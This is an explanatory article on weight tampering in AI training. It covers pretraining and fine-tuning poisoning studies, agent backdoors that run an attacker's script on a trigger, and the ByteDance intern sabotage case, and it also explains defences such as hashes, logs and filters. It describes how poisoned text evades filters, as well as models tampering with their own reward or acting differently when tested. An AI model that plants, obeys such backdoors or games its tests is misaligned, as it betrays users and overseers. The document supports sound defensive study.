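# Weight tampering in AI training pipelines: how altered weights and training signals corrupt what a model learns to pursue

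## How training gives a model its objective, and where that can be altered

Weight tampering is an unauthorised or unintended change to an AI model's weights, the numbers in its neural network that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Someone can change the weights directly by editing the file that stores them. The change can also come indirectly, through the data, human feedback, software or hardware used in training.

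What a large language model pursues is determined by billions of numbers called weights. The model has no separate record of its objective, so a reviewer cannot read it the way they could read a conventional program's instructions. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, treat protecting the weights as a problem of integrity, the information security term for keeping data and systems authentic and uncorrupted. They divide attacks into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker. Sabotage tends to show up on benchmarks, but subversion can leave every score unchanged.

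### Weights, loss and gradient

A neural network passes data through layers of simple connected units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, explains that a weight is the strength of one connection between units. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 175 billion weights.

Training changes the weights in small steps. A language model trains on text split into tokens (words or fragments of words). Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how poor these predictions are. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The gradient has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight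 increased slightly. Moving each weight slightly in the direction opposite to the sign of its entry therefore lowers the loss.

Computing the gradient over the whole dataset before every step would cost far too much, so training draws a small random batch each time. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out the resulting rule in symbols. In words it is:

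> new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss on a batch of data

Suppose a weight is 0.50, its entry in the gradient is 2 and the step size is 0.01. The update subtracts 0.01 × 2, so the new weight is 0.48. Training updates all the weights this way at once, then repeats the process with another batch. The software that carries out the updates is called the optimiser. Developers mostly use variants of this rule such as Adam, which adapts the step to each weight. They also save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints.

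No term in the rule refers to what the developer wants. Aboulalaâ similarly points out that the loss measures how well the model fits the text, regardless of whether the text is correct. The loss also doesn't depend on where the text came from. In a batch of a hundred documents, each one supplies a hundredth of the gradient, regardless of who wrote it.

### From pretraining to reward

Developers apply some version of this rule in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and produces a base model with broad knowledge but little tendency to apply it usefully. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages, shows how two models completed a sentence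 about who was US president in 2006. The base model gave the name and then continued with unrelated scraps of web text, while a model that had gone through the later stages gave the name and the dates of the two terms, then stopped.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, something scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A program can often score answers in mathematics or code by checking them. No such program exists for qualities like helpfulness, so developers have people compare pairs of answers, then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. They then use the reward model's scores to train the first model.

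Lambert describes such a reward as at best a proxy for what the developer wants, and warns that training against it too hard produces answers that score well without being good. A reward model is also a set of trained weights, so anyone who tampers with the comparisons it learns from can corrupt both the reward model and every model trained on its scores.

The data, labels, comparisons, rewards and penalties together make up the training signal: whatever tells training which way to move the weights.

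### Where the update can go wrong

Every term of the update rule corresponds to something physical or digital that a person, a bug or a fault can change.

- The old weights sit in a file between steps and between stages. Anyone with write access can edit that file or put another in its place. Banerjee and Aarne worry little about crude edits such as random noise, because these make the loss jump and developers log the loss at each checkpoint. They worry more about a swap, in which an attacker trains a corrupted model separately and substitutes it for the real one.
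- The batch comes from a dataset. Inserting or altering data or feedback there is poisoning, and the optimiser then does the attacker's work in the ordinary course of training.
- The loss or reward comes out of code, labels and often a reward model. If the code gets the sign wrong, the weight in the example above moves to 0.52 when it should move to 0.48, and every update teaches the opposite of the intended lesson.
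- The step size and the rest of the optimiser are software. One altered line can magnify the effect of some batches or skip others, with the dataset untouched.
- The arithmetic happens on chips. With many thousands of them in a large run, a defective one can return a wrong number without any error message.

An alteration to the weights also tends to persist. Each update starts from the existing weights, so training carries the change forward unless a later batch produces a gradient that works against it. Behaviour that appears only under rare conditions produces very little such gradient, because the batches hardly ever contain those conditions. Researchers call such planted behaviour a backdoor, and they call the word, date, event or situation that switches it on the trigger.

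### The objective trained for and the objective learned

Even without tampering, a model can learn a different objective from the one its developer trains for. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) illustrates this with a maze. An agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same rewards in every training maze, so the agent could learn either objective. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may go to the doors or to the red objects, and nobody could tell which from its training record.

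The learned objective is what the trained model's behaviour in fact aims at, which is close to what Hubinger and colleagues call the "behavioral objective". They point out that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without trying to do anything, and almost any object can be described as if it had a goal. For studying tampering, it is enough that the model's behaviour consistently tends toward some outcome, whether or not anything inside the model resembles a plan.

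Once training ends, what the model does depends on its weights and its input. The reward function the developer wrote no longer has any influence, so a change to the weights can redirect the model while all the documents describing its purpose stay accurate. A planted objective is a learned objective that someone other than the legitimate developer, or a researcher running a test, put in the model. It may be as narrow as writing insecure code for one company, or as broad as a secret loyalty, which *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines as undisclosed service to a specific actor's interests.

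### Validity: what the developer's evidence supports

When developers say that a model pursues X, they are usually inferring it from the fact that they trained the model for X and it passed their tests. The inference is valid if that evidence supports the conclusion. It relies on several assumptions, and different kinds of tampering make different assumptions false.

| What the inference takes for granted | Tampering that makes it false |
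|---|---|
| The data, feedback and rewards expressed X | Poisoned documents or comparisons; a bug in the reward; a model that scores well by cheating |
| The computer carried out the updates as written | Altered optimiser code; a faulty chip |
| The weights under test, and later in use, are the ones that training produced | An edited or swapped checkpoint |
| A model that pursued something else would have failed a test | A backdoor whose trigger the tests lack; a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test |

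The maze example shows that the inference can fail even when everything in the left-hand column is true, because training a model for X does not guarantee that it learns to pursue X. Tampering makes such failures harder to test for. A developer who knows the training signal can reason about how it might mislead a model and write tests for those mistakes, such as mazes with blue doors. If the signal was not what the developer believes, those tests check for the wrong mistakes.

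A model can still be good despite a loss of validity, since a corrupted weight may do no harm and a poisoned document may have no effect. In that case, the developer's claim about the model is true partly by luck.

### Who or what does the altering

Tampering has four sources: outsiders, insiders, faulty processes and the model being trained.

Outsiders can influence pretraining without breaking into anything, because developers collect much of the data from public websites. Banerjee and Aarne compare planting material there to "spray and pray", because the attacker cannot tell whether it will survive filtering or have the intended effect. They consider states the most likely attackers and ordinary cybercriminals unlikely to try, since theft and extortion pay better.

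Insiders face fewer obstacles than outsiders because most fine-tuning data is private, and an employee who can read the filtering code can write data that passes the filter. Executives are harder to guard against than junior engineers in one respect, since they can often override security controls and give a business reason for unusual access. But engineers work on the pipeline every day and attract less notice.

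Most lists of attackers omit faulty processes because such processes involve no attacker. But Microsoft noted in backdoor research published in February 2026 that benign failures, as well as malice, could produce a model that behaves normally in most cases but differently under specific conditions. Nobody designs a fault to escape notice, so a fault is more likely than an attack to produce something conspicuous, though tests can still miss some faults before release.

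The model being trained can also tamper with its own training. In reward tampering, a model interferes with the process that computes its reward, and if this increases the reward, the update rule reinforces the interference like any other successful behaviour. Models also help to build other models. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), Banerjee and Aarne describe how a rogue human or AI model inside a company could poison the synthetic data, reinforcement learning environments or evaluations it helps to produce, or corrupt the training code. They thought that models at the time were probably not capable enough to mount such an attack, but that this could change soon.

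### Provenance, inspection and tests of behaviour

The available checks fall into three families, and each can answer a different question.

Provenance checks establish that weights, data or code are the ones the developer approved and have not changed since. The basic tool is a checksum, a short number computed from a file. In practice, any change to the file changes its checksum. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signed checkpoints, verified at each stage of development, as the most promising defence against a swap. But a signature does not show that the data used to produce a checkpoint was safe. If the developer's own pipeline took in a poisoned document, the resulting checkpoint would still pass verification. Recording where data came from helps with this problem, and reading the data helps to a limited extent. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment, Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge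 told exactly how the attack worked still failed to filter out the poisoned samples.

Inspecting weights means examining the numbers, or the internal activity they produce, for signs of an unwanted objective. It requires access to the model's files and some idea of what tampering looks like inside the model. Microsoft built such a scanner and recommends using it as one component among several.

Behavioural tests give the model inputs and judge its outputs. They are the only kind of method available to someone who can only query the model, and they directly test what the model does, which is what people care about. An audit, a search for unwanted objectives in a trained model, may combine behavioural tests with inspection and a search of the training data. Monitoring a model after release can limit damage by blocking harmful actions, but it doesn't establish what the model is pursuing.

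### How likely random tests are to meet a trigger

Take a backdoor whose trigger turns up in one input per million, and suppose that the developer runs 100,000 tests, drawn at random from the same kind of inputs. If p is the chance that a single input contains the trigger, the chance that it does not is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent inputs all lack it is (1 − p)^n. The chance of meeting the trigger at least once is therefore

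> 1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − (0.999999)^100,000 ≈ 0.095

or about 10%. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the general form of this expression, with a separate probability for each query. A million tests would raise the figure to 63%, and 95% would take about three million. All of this assumes that the backdoor fires every time and that the tester notices, which is generous if the planted behaviour is a subtle bug in a long program.

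A clean result is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor is absent. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model had this backdoor should still put the chance at about 47.5% after 100,000 tests without a failure. Those tests do rule out, with 95% confidence, a trigger more common than about one input in 33,000.

Jones and colleagues say that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. At a billion queries a day, the one-in-a-million trigger would occur about a thousand times daily. OpenAI has run some of the largest realistic tests, replaying past user conversations with a new model before release. The replays help with models that recognise tests. GPT-5.2 labelled nearly 100% of traditional test sets as evaluations, but only about 5% of both real and replayed conversations. The replays do not solve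 the problem of rare triggers. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives one in 200,000 messages as the limit below which the method cannot be expected to measure a behaviour.

For some rare behaviours, targeted sampling can do better than random sampling, which is expected to hit an event of probability p only N × p times in N samples (0.1 times in the example here). *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by breaking one small probability into a chain of larger ones. To study answers of runaway length, the method finds prompts that give fairly long answers, searches near those for prompts that give longer ones, and so on. Six steps, each with a probability of one in ten, multiply to a probability of one in a million. Jones and colleagues instead extrapolate from the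 queries in a small test set that come closest to failing. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk of misuse at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten.

Both methods need near misses. Answer length can provide them because it varies by degree, and so can refusals, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a small measurable chance of complying. A sharp backdoor may provide none, because every prompt without the trigger gets a normal answer and no prompt looks closer to the trigger than another. The attacker also chooses the trigger, so p could be far below one in a million. If the trigger is an event that has not happened yet, and no tester thinks to invent it, p is zero throughout testing and the formula gives zero for any number of tests.

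## Poisoned documents in the pretraining data

An outsider can most easily plant a backdoor in the public text that developers collect for pretraining. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control some percentage of the dataset to succeed, such as 0.1%. Large models therefore looked fairly safe, because they train on more text and an attacker couldn't realistically supply 0.1% of a very large dataset.

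Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* and found it wrong for a simple backdoor. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant it at every model size they tried, up to 13 billion parameters (weights). The study was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

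### The 250-document experiment

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using a given amount of computation well. The smallest model therefore received 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. To separate the effects of model size and the amount of clean data, they also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of data. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

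Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learns to predict such documents learns to produce gibberish after the trigger. An attacker could use a backdoor like this to make a model useless whenever it reads a page containing the trigger. The team chose gibberish mainly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code can only be measured reliably after the model has been fine-tuned for coding.

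They measured success with perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, which is the uncertainty of a coin flip, and a loss of 4.6 gives a perplexity of about 100. They had each model continue 300 ordinary excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded.

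The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. With 500, the curves for the four sizes mostly overlapped. All the models still wrote normally without the trigger.

### Why the number of documents matters more than the share

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. For the largest model, the poisoned share was

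> 420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016 = 0.00016%

or about one token in 620,000. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the same dataset would have to place 260 million tokens, which is about 155,000 documents of that length. Under the old assumption, the attacker's work grows in proportion to the dataset. If the number is constant, the work stays the same while the dataset grows, and a bigger dataset also gives the attacker more places to plant something.

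The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant as the amount of clean data grows, which is consistent with the update rule. Clean documents hardly ever contain the trigger, so adding billions more of them produces hardly any gradient against the backdoor.

A second set of experiments supports this. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters from the open Pythia family and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. But when they packed many poisoned examples into one batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, and all the examples in a batch contribute to a single update.

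None of this carries over to an attack on a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share of the pretraining data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

> Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, ε is the poisoned share, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. In the simplest theory a is 2, because a small poisoned share moves the best weights by a distance proportional to ε, and the loss near its minimum rises with the square of that distance. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare examples that carry an unusual amount of the signal. But with any positive exponent, the damage shrinks as the share does. At 0.00016%, an attempt to make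 a model worse across the board should have almost no effect, because the ordinary text in every batch counteracts that kind of corruption.

### From gibberish to a harmful action

Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant, since the trigger makes the model stop working rather than pursue a goal. A planted objective, such as a secret loyalty, would have to produce different actions in different situations to serve the attacker's purpose, and a model could learn little of that from 250 copies of one fixed association. Anthropic acknowledged in its account of the study that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours, and that earlier work had found it harder to plant insecure code or a way around safety guardrails. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly treats the result as making attacks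 on frontier models more plausible, but not as proof that 250 documents could teach such a model to steal data.

The team also put the poisoned documents into the datasets directly. A real attacker would have to get them included, which Anthropic thinks has always been the main obstacle. It argues that an attacker who could guarantee that one web page is included could simply make that page longer.

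In the most important extension so far, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues planted a harmful backdoor. When the trigger appears, an AI agent working at a computer's command line downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so one fixed association lets the attacker do whatever they later want on the machine. This gives the attacker some of the flexibility of a planted objective without the model having to learn one.

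They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents. One trigger was a rare string of punctuation that the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on the targeted company's computers. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

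| Parameters | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting one success in 32 favors the attacker, although Hu and colleagues point out that a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times. None of the test paths appeared in the poisoned documents, so the models had learned a category of trigger, not just a list of strings. Such a trigger could be almost absent from a general test set but common on the victim's machines.

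The wording of the poisoned documents made a large difference. Documents that stated the rule in passing, in ordinary technical prose, worked better in most cases than documents that imitated a conversation in which the agent obeys the trigger. This is probably because a model that believes a situation calls for a certain behavior can act on that belief in a conversation format it has never seen, while a pattern it learned by imitation is tied to the original format.

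Hu and colleagues don't settle whether a near-constant number of documents is enough for an attack like this. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the larger ones did not see more clean data. The main dose was 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times the 420,000 in the 250-document experiment. But the attack on the largest model still sometimes succeeded when only 0.0005% of the data was poisoned, which is 500,000 tokens and close to the dose in the 250-document experiment.

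### What later training does to the backdoor

Some developers release base models straight from pretraining, but most people use assistants and agents that have been trained further. A backdoor planted in pretraining reaches those users only if it survives the later training. Souly and colleagues did not test their gibberish backdoor against realistic later training. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Simulated safety training, in which the model saw German questions with English answers, worked much faster, bringing the attack's success rate close to zero in the Pythia model. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that the team had poisoned during fine-tuning, about 100 such examples cut the rate to below 30%.

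The agent backdoor hardly weakened. With the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on human preferences, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate was low before these stages because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands. Clean fine-tuning taught it the format, and the backdoor began to work. A developer who tested for the behaviour right after pretraining could therefore have found very little.

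These results are compatible because the simulated safety training directly contradicted the planted behaviour, teaching the model to answer in English when it might otherwise use German. The clean agent training involved nothing related to the malicious command, so it produced little gradient to remove it. That suggests later training works fairly well against behaviour the developer already knows to train against, such as complying with dangerous requests, but poorly against behaviour nobody has thought of.

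Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the poisoning either. Before fine-tuning, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. The finished agents never issued the malicious command on a set of ordinary command-line tasks.

### Ten examples in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, but the number of poisoned examples seems to matter there too. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, and 50 to 90 poisoned ones were enough to make the language switch work more than 80% of the time, regardless of the dataset's size. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with clean examples can even strengthen its effect, though the experiments used small models and mostly harmless traits, such as a preference for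 owls.

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, used ten poisoned examples to put a backdoor in an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). According to Digital Trends, she first trained the model to use different JavaScript conventions from the ones it was told to use. She then added the backdoor, and the model reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost under $100. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

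The number ten is less surprising given that Paxton-Fear ran the training herself and so chose the settings. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments, a larger step size alone cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. Her result is hard to compare with the controlled studies because the article gives no success rate, but the ease of the attack is believable. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada fine-tuned a backdoor into five open-weight models with different designs, and they still behaved normally outside the targeted setting. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

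Paxton-Fear's demonstration mostly concerns people who download models from strangers. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies to Semgrep's argument that nobody can properly inspect such models. It points out that a maliciously fine-tuned model is a new file with a new checksum, so anyone who checks that they have the original developer's release is unaffected. The main practical difference with poisoned pretraining data is that the developer's own release contains the backdoor and therefore passes the same check.

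### The DeepSeek claim

Banerjee and Aarne say that an attack of this kind has already happened outside the laboratory. According to them, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, in 2025 by placing malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training. The text supposedly taught the model to bypass its safety guardrails.

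The support for this claim is thin, since the executive summary of their report states it as fact and gives no measurements. Finding a prompt that gets past R1's guardrails would not be enough, because people regularly find such prompts for models that haven't been poisoned. A model with web search could also read the text in the repository while answering, without any change to its weights. Establishing a backdoor would require evidence that the text was in the training data and, ideally, a comparison with a similar model trained without it. Hu and colleagues had such a comparison, and their clean models never issued the malicious command. Outsiders cannot make one for R1 because DeepSeek published the weights but not the training data.

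The claim is plausible given how little text the controlled experiments needed, but it is an anecdote and not a confirmed case of poisoned pretraining.

### Tracking sources, filtering and logging

A developer can record where each document came from and exclude sources it doesn't trust. This helps against obscure websites set up for an attack. It works less well when anyone can edit a trusted source, because the record would still correctly list that source for every altered page. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of one widely used pretraining dataset. That is roughly 1,700 times the poisoned share of their largest model's training data.

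Filters that examine the text itself could probably catch the documents in the 250-document experiment, because any language model assigns a very high loss to long runs of random tokens. If 100 documents are too few for the attack to work, removing 60% of the 250 would be enough to stop it. An attacker could respond by planting more. If a filter removes 90% of them, planting 2,500 documents would leave 250 in place, and the 2,500 would make up only 0.0016% of the largest dataset before filtering.

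Stricter filters also throw away good data, since real text is full of oddities. Wrongly rejecting 1% of the clean text for the 13-billion-parameter model would discard 2.6 billion tokens to catch 420,000 poisoned ones. The most effective documents from the agent experiments also contain few oddities for a filter to detect. One was a note about a routine software fix that mentioned the malicious command as an installation step. Souly and colleagues also point to a 2025 method that teaches a model a planted response without including that response in the data.

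Anthropic argues that the defender has an advantage here, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text first and the defender can inspect both the data and the trained model afterwards. Forethought's research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes how an attacker could overcome this advantage. An insider who can run the company's filter can keep revising the poisoned text until it passes. Someone with access to the half-trained weights might even search for innocent-looking text that would produce the change they want. The note suggests restricting knowledge of how the filter works and taking extra care with any data created during the training run.

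A tamper-evident log records what the model trained on. Each entry contains a checksum of some of the data and the checksum of the previous entry. Altering an old entry changes every later checksum, so comparing the latest one with a copy stored elsewhere reveals the change. If the log covers everything that reaches the optimiser, it is hard for an insider to add data unnoticed. If someone later discovers a poisoned page, the log also shows which checkpoints were saved before the model trained on it, so the developer can restart from one of those.

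But a log, like a signature on a checkpoint, does not show that the data was safe. It records a poisoned web page accurately, but that entry is useful only once somebody suspects the page. Forethought still considers complete, tamper-proof records of training data necessary in the long run, partly because people auditing the finished model could then search the data too. In January 2026, the note's author suspected that frontier companies audited their trained models but did not keep such records or reliably prevent someone from swapping the weights.

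## The ByteDance sabotage case and the records that expose tampering

Someone who works on a training run may be able to change the code or the weights directly, without having to get documents past a filter. The best-known case happened in 2024 at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. An intern interfered with a colleague's training runs, and ByteDance dismissed him and later sued him. He now admits to some interference, but he and his former colleagues disagree about how much he did and how he did it.

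### What ByteDance confirmed and what it sued for

The story spread through WeChat groups on October 18, 2024. According to the messages translated in ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs*, hacked code had reached more than 8,000 training chips and losses might exceed tens of millions of dollars.

The next day ByteDance confirmed a much smaller incident. It said an intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in its commercial technology team, according to the English version that Futurism published. It had dismissed him in August. ByteDance said the interference had not affected its commercial projects or its large models. Mo and Goh of Reuters report that ByteDance called the figures for chips and losses "seriously exaggerated". The company gave no figure of its own, as Lv noted in *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern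 Sabotaged AI Model Training*.

In November ByteDance sued the intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing court. According to TechNode, the company asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), 20,000 yuan for expenses, and a public apology. It alleged that Tian had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. The company made the same accusation in an internal notice, which Chen describes in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*.

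ByteDance won much less than it wanted. The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit all his wages, according to Bloomberg, which saw the ruling and whose report is relayed by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of wages plus some of the company's legal costs, so it's unclear whether he must forfeit the wages in addition to that sum. He also says the court rejected ByteDance's other demands. Phoenix's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an appeal was pending and the ruling had not been published. A ruling on breach of contract supports the claim that Tian broke his obligations, but outsiders can't use it to determine which changes he made to the code.

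### Tian's account and his former colleagues' account

In 2024 Tian repeatedly denied wrongdoing, according to an unnamed ByteDance source in Chen's article. In a podcast released on October 12, 2026, he admitted interfering with another intern's programs. He said this intern had been taking over other people's computing resources and shutting down their jobs, and that the team's leader had not dealt with it. He rejects the word "poisoning" and says he accepts the court's award.

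The anonymous posts from 2024, by people who presented themselves as Tian's former colleagues, make much more serious allegations. In ChinaTalk's translation, they allege that Tian changed random seeds and optimiser code, killed other people's processes, altered colleagues' weights, and used checkpoints to gain access to the system. They also allege that he attended the daily troubleshooting meetings and adapted his attacks to what he heard. After the podcast, former colleagues published a longer statement with similar allegations, code excerpts, and the names of five people who had worked on or alongside the affected projects.

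| | ByteDance | Tian in 2026 | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | June and July 2024 | About five times in about ten days | March to July 2024 |
| Method | Writing and altering code | A program, written with GPT's help, that froze or stopped jobs | Altered libraries, optimiser code, seeds and weights; killed processes |
| Affected | A research project | One other intern | Two projects, LlamaGen and Goku |
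| Motive | Unhappy with resource allocation | Stopping the other intern's behaviour | Short of computing power |

The colleagues' version is the most detailed, and they put their names to it, so they could face consequences if it is false. But it is one side's account in a continuing dispute, and 凤凰网 found no court ruling that confirms its specific allegations. ByteDance's version lies between the other two. Two months is much longer than ten days, and "altering code" seems to describe more than stopping a program.

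### What each alleged change would do to a run

A large training run spreads the work over many machines. In the simplest arrangement, each machine holds a copy of the weights and computes a gradient on its own share of the batch. The machines then average their gradients and apply the same update, so the copies stay identical. PyTorch, the open-source library the team used, handles much of this. Someone who alters the copy of PyTorch installed on a machine can affect every run on that machine without changing the researchers' own code.

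**Random seeds.** Computers shuffle training data using a sequence of numbers that looks random but depends entirely on a starting number, the seed. Machines that start from the same seed produce the same shuffled list and can divide it up without overlap. The colleagues say that Tian replaced the seed with the current time in nanoseconds. Each machine would then take its share from a differently shuffled list. With 100 machines, the chance that none of them picks a particular example in one pass through the data is

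> (1 − 1/100)^100 ≈ 0.37

so the run would skip about 37% of the examples in that pass and use many others more than once. Different examples would go missing each time, so a model that made several passes might not suffer much. The greater harm is to debugging, because nobody could repeat the run to see why it had failed.

*AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), explains two of the alleged changes to the optimiser code. One moved the weights in the direction that increases the error. The other doubled the size of each step while the logs showed normal values. If either change affects only one machine, that machine's copy of the weights stops matching the others. The machine then contributes gradients calculated for the wrong weights, and averaging spreads the error to every other machine.

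LlamaGen was an image generation project that used an existing language model, T5, to turn captions into numbers. The colleagues say that Tian added random noise to T5's weights and then rescaled them to their original overall size. An image model trained on scrambled captions has little chance of learning what the words refer to, but a monitor that tracks only the weights' overall size would not detect the change.

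Killing a process on one machine leaves the others waiting for a gradient that never arrives, which can hang the whole job. The team then has to restart from the last checkpoint and loses the work done since.

### Why sabotage can pass for ordinary instability

Large training runs often fail without anyone attacking them. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, about one every three hours. Goku, ByteDance's video generation project, ran on about a hundred machines with several hundred chips, according to 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026). At Meta's rate per chip, a cluster of 800 chips would be interrupted about every two and a half days.

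The colleagues say that Goku's training at first broke down every day or two, which an engineer could reasonably have blamed on bad luck or immature code. Later, they say, it could hardly run for two or three hours. That failure rate is roughly 25 times the one estimated from Meta's figures, and by then the team clearly had an unusual problem. But the rate alone couldn't identify the cause, because new code, a faulty network, damaged data or a defective chip can all make the loss jump or a job hang. Faults that appear at random on one machine out of a hundred are especially hard to trace, because the machine usually works when someone tests it alone.

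The colleagues describe teams in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle taking turns watching the training around the clock. If Tian did attend the meetings where they discussed their findings, he would have known which explanation they planned to test next.

By their account, they found the cause partly by chance. On July 30 someone noticed altered PyTorch code on one machine, and the machine's login records showed that only its owner and Tian had used it. Tian told his manager that he had just wanted to study the code. The next day another colleague found files in Tian's personal directory that seemed to match the failures of previous months.

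### Ruining a model and redirecting it

The alleged changes would all make a model worse or stop it from training. Random noise and reversed updates don't teach a model to favour anyone or to behave differently when a trigger appears. In Banerjee and Aarne's terms, this is sabotage, and the case provides no evidence that anyone at ByteDance attempted subversion.

But someone who can alter the optimiser or replace a weights file can in principle also use that access to train in a planted objective. In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* that an attacker can slow down training or plant a backdoor by changing only the order of the batches. They worked with small models, and a seed taken from the clock doesn't give an attacker that control. Still, their result means that a record of the data a model saw is incomplete unless it includes the order.

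Redirecting a model is technically harder than ruining it, because training has to keep working, but it is less likely to prompt an investigation. The ByteDance team investigated because its runs kept failing, and it still took weeks or months to find the cause. The team would have had no reason to investigate a model with a planted objective and normal benchmark scores. Developers who want to catch this kind of tampering need to keep records and check them routinely, even when nothing seems wrong.

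### Hashes and signatures

According to the colleagues, LlamaGen's lead author eventually downloaded a fresh copy of T5 and the problem went away, but nobody worked out why. Comparing the old file's checksum with that of the published file would have shown within minutes that the old file had changed.

The check needs a cryptographic hash, which is a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same value. SHA-256, the usual choice, computes a 256-bit value from a file of any size. Modification dates are much weaker evidence. The colleagues say that altered system files kept their original dates, so comparing hashes would have revealed the changes but checking dates would not. An engineer who has both versions of a weight file can then compare the weights to find what changed, which a hash mismatch alone doesn't show.

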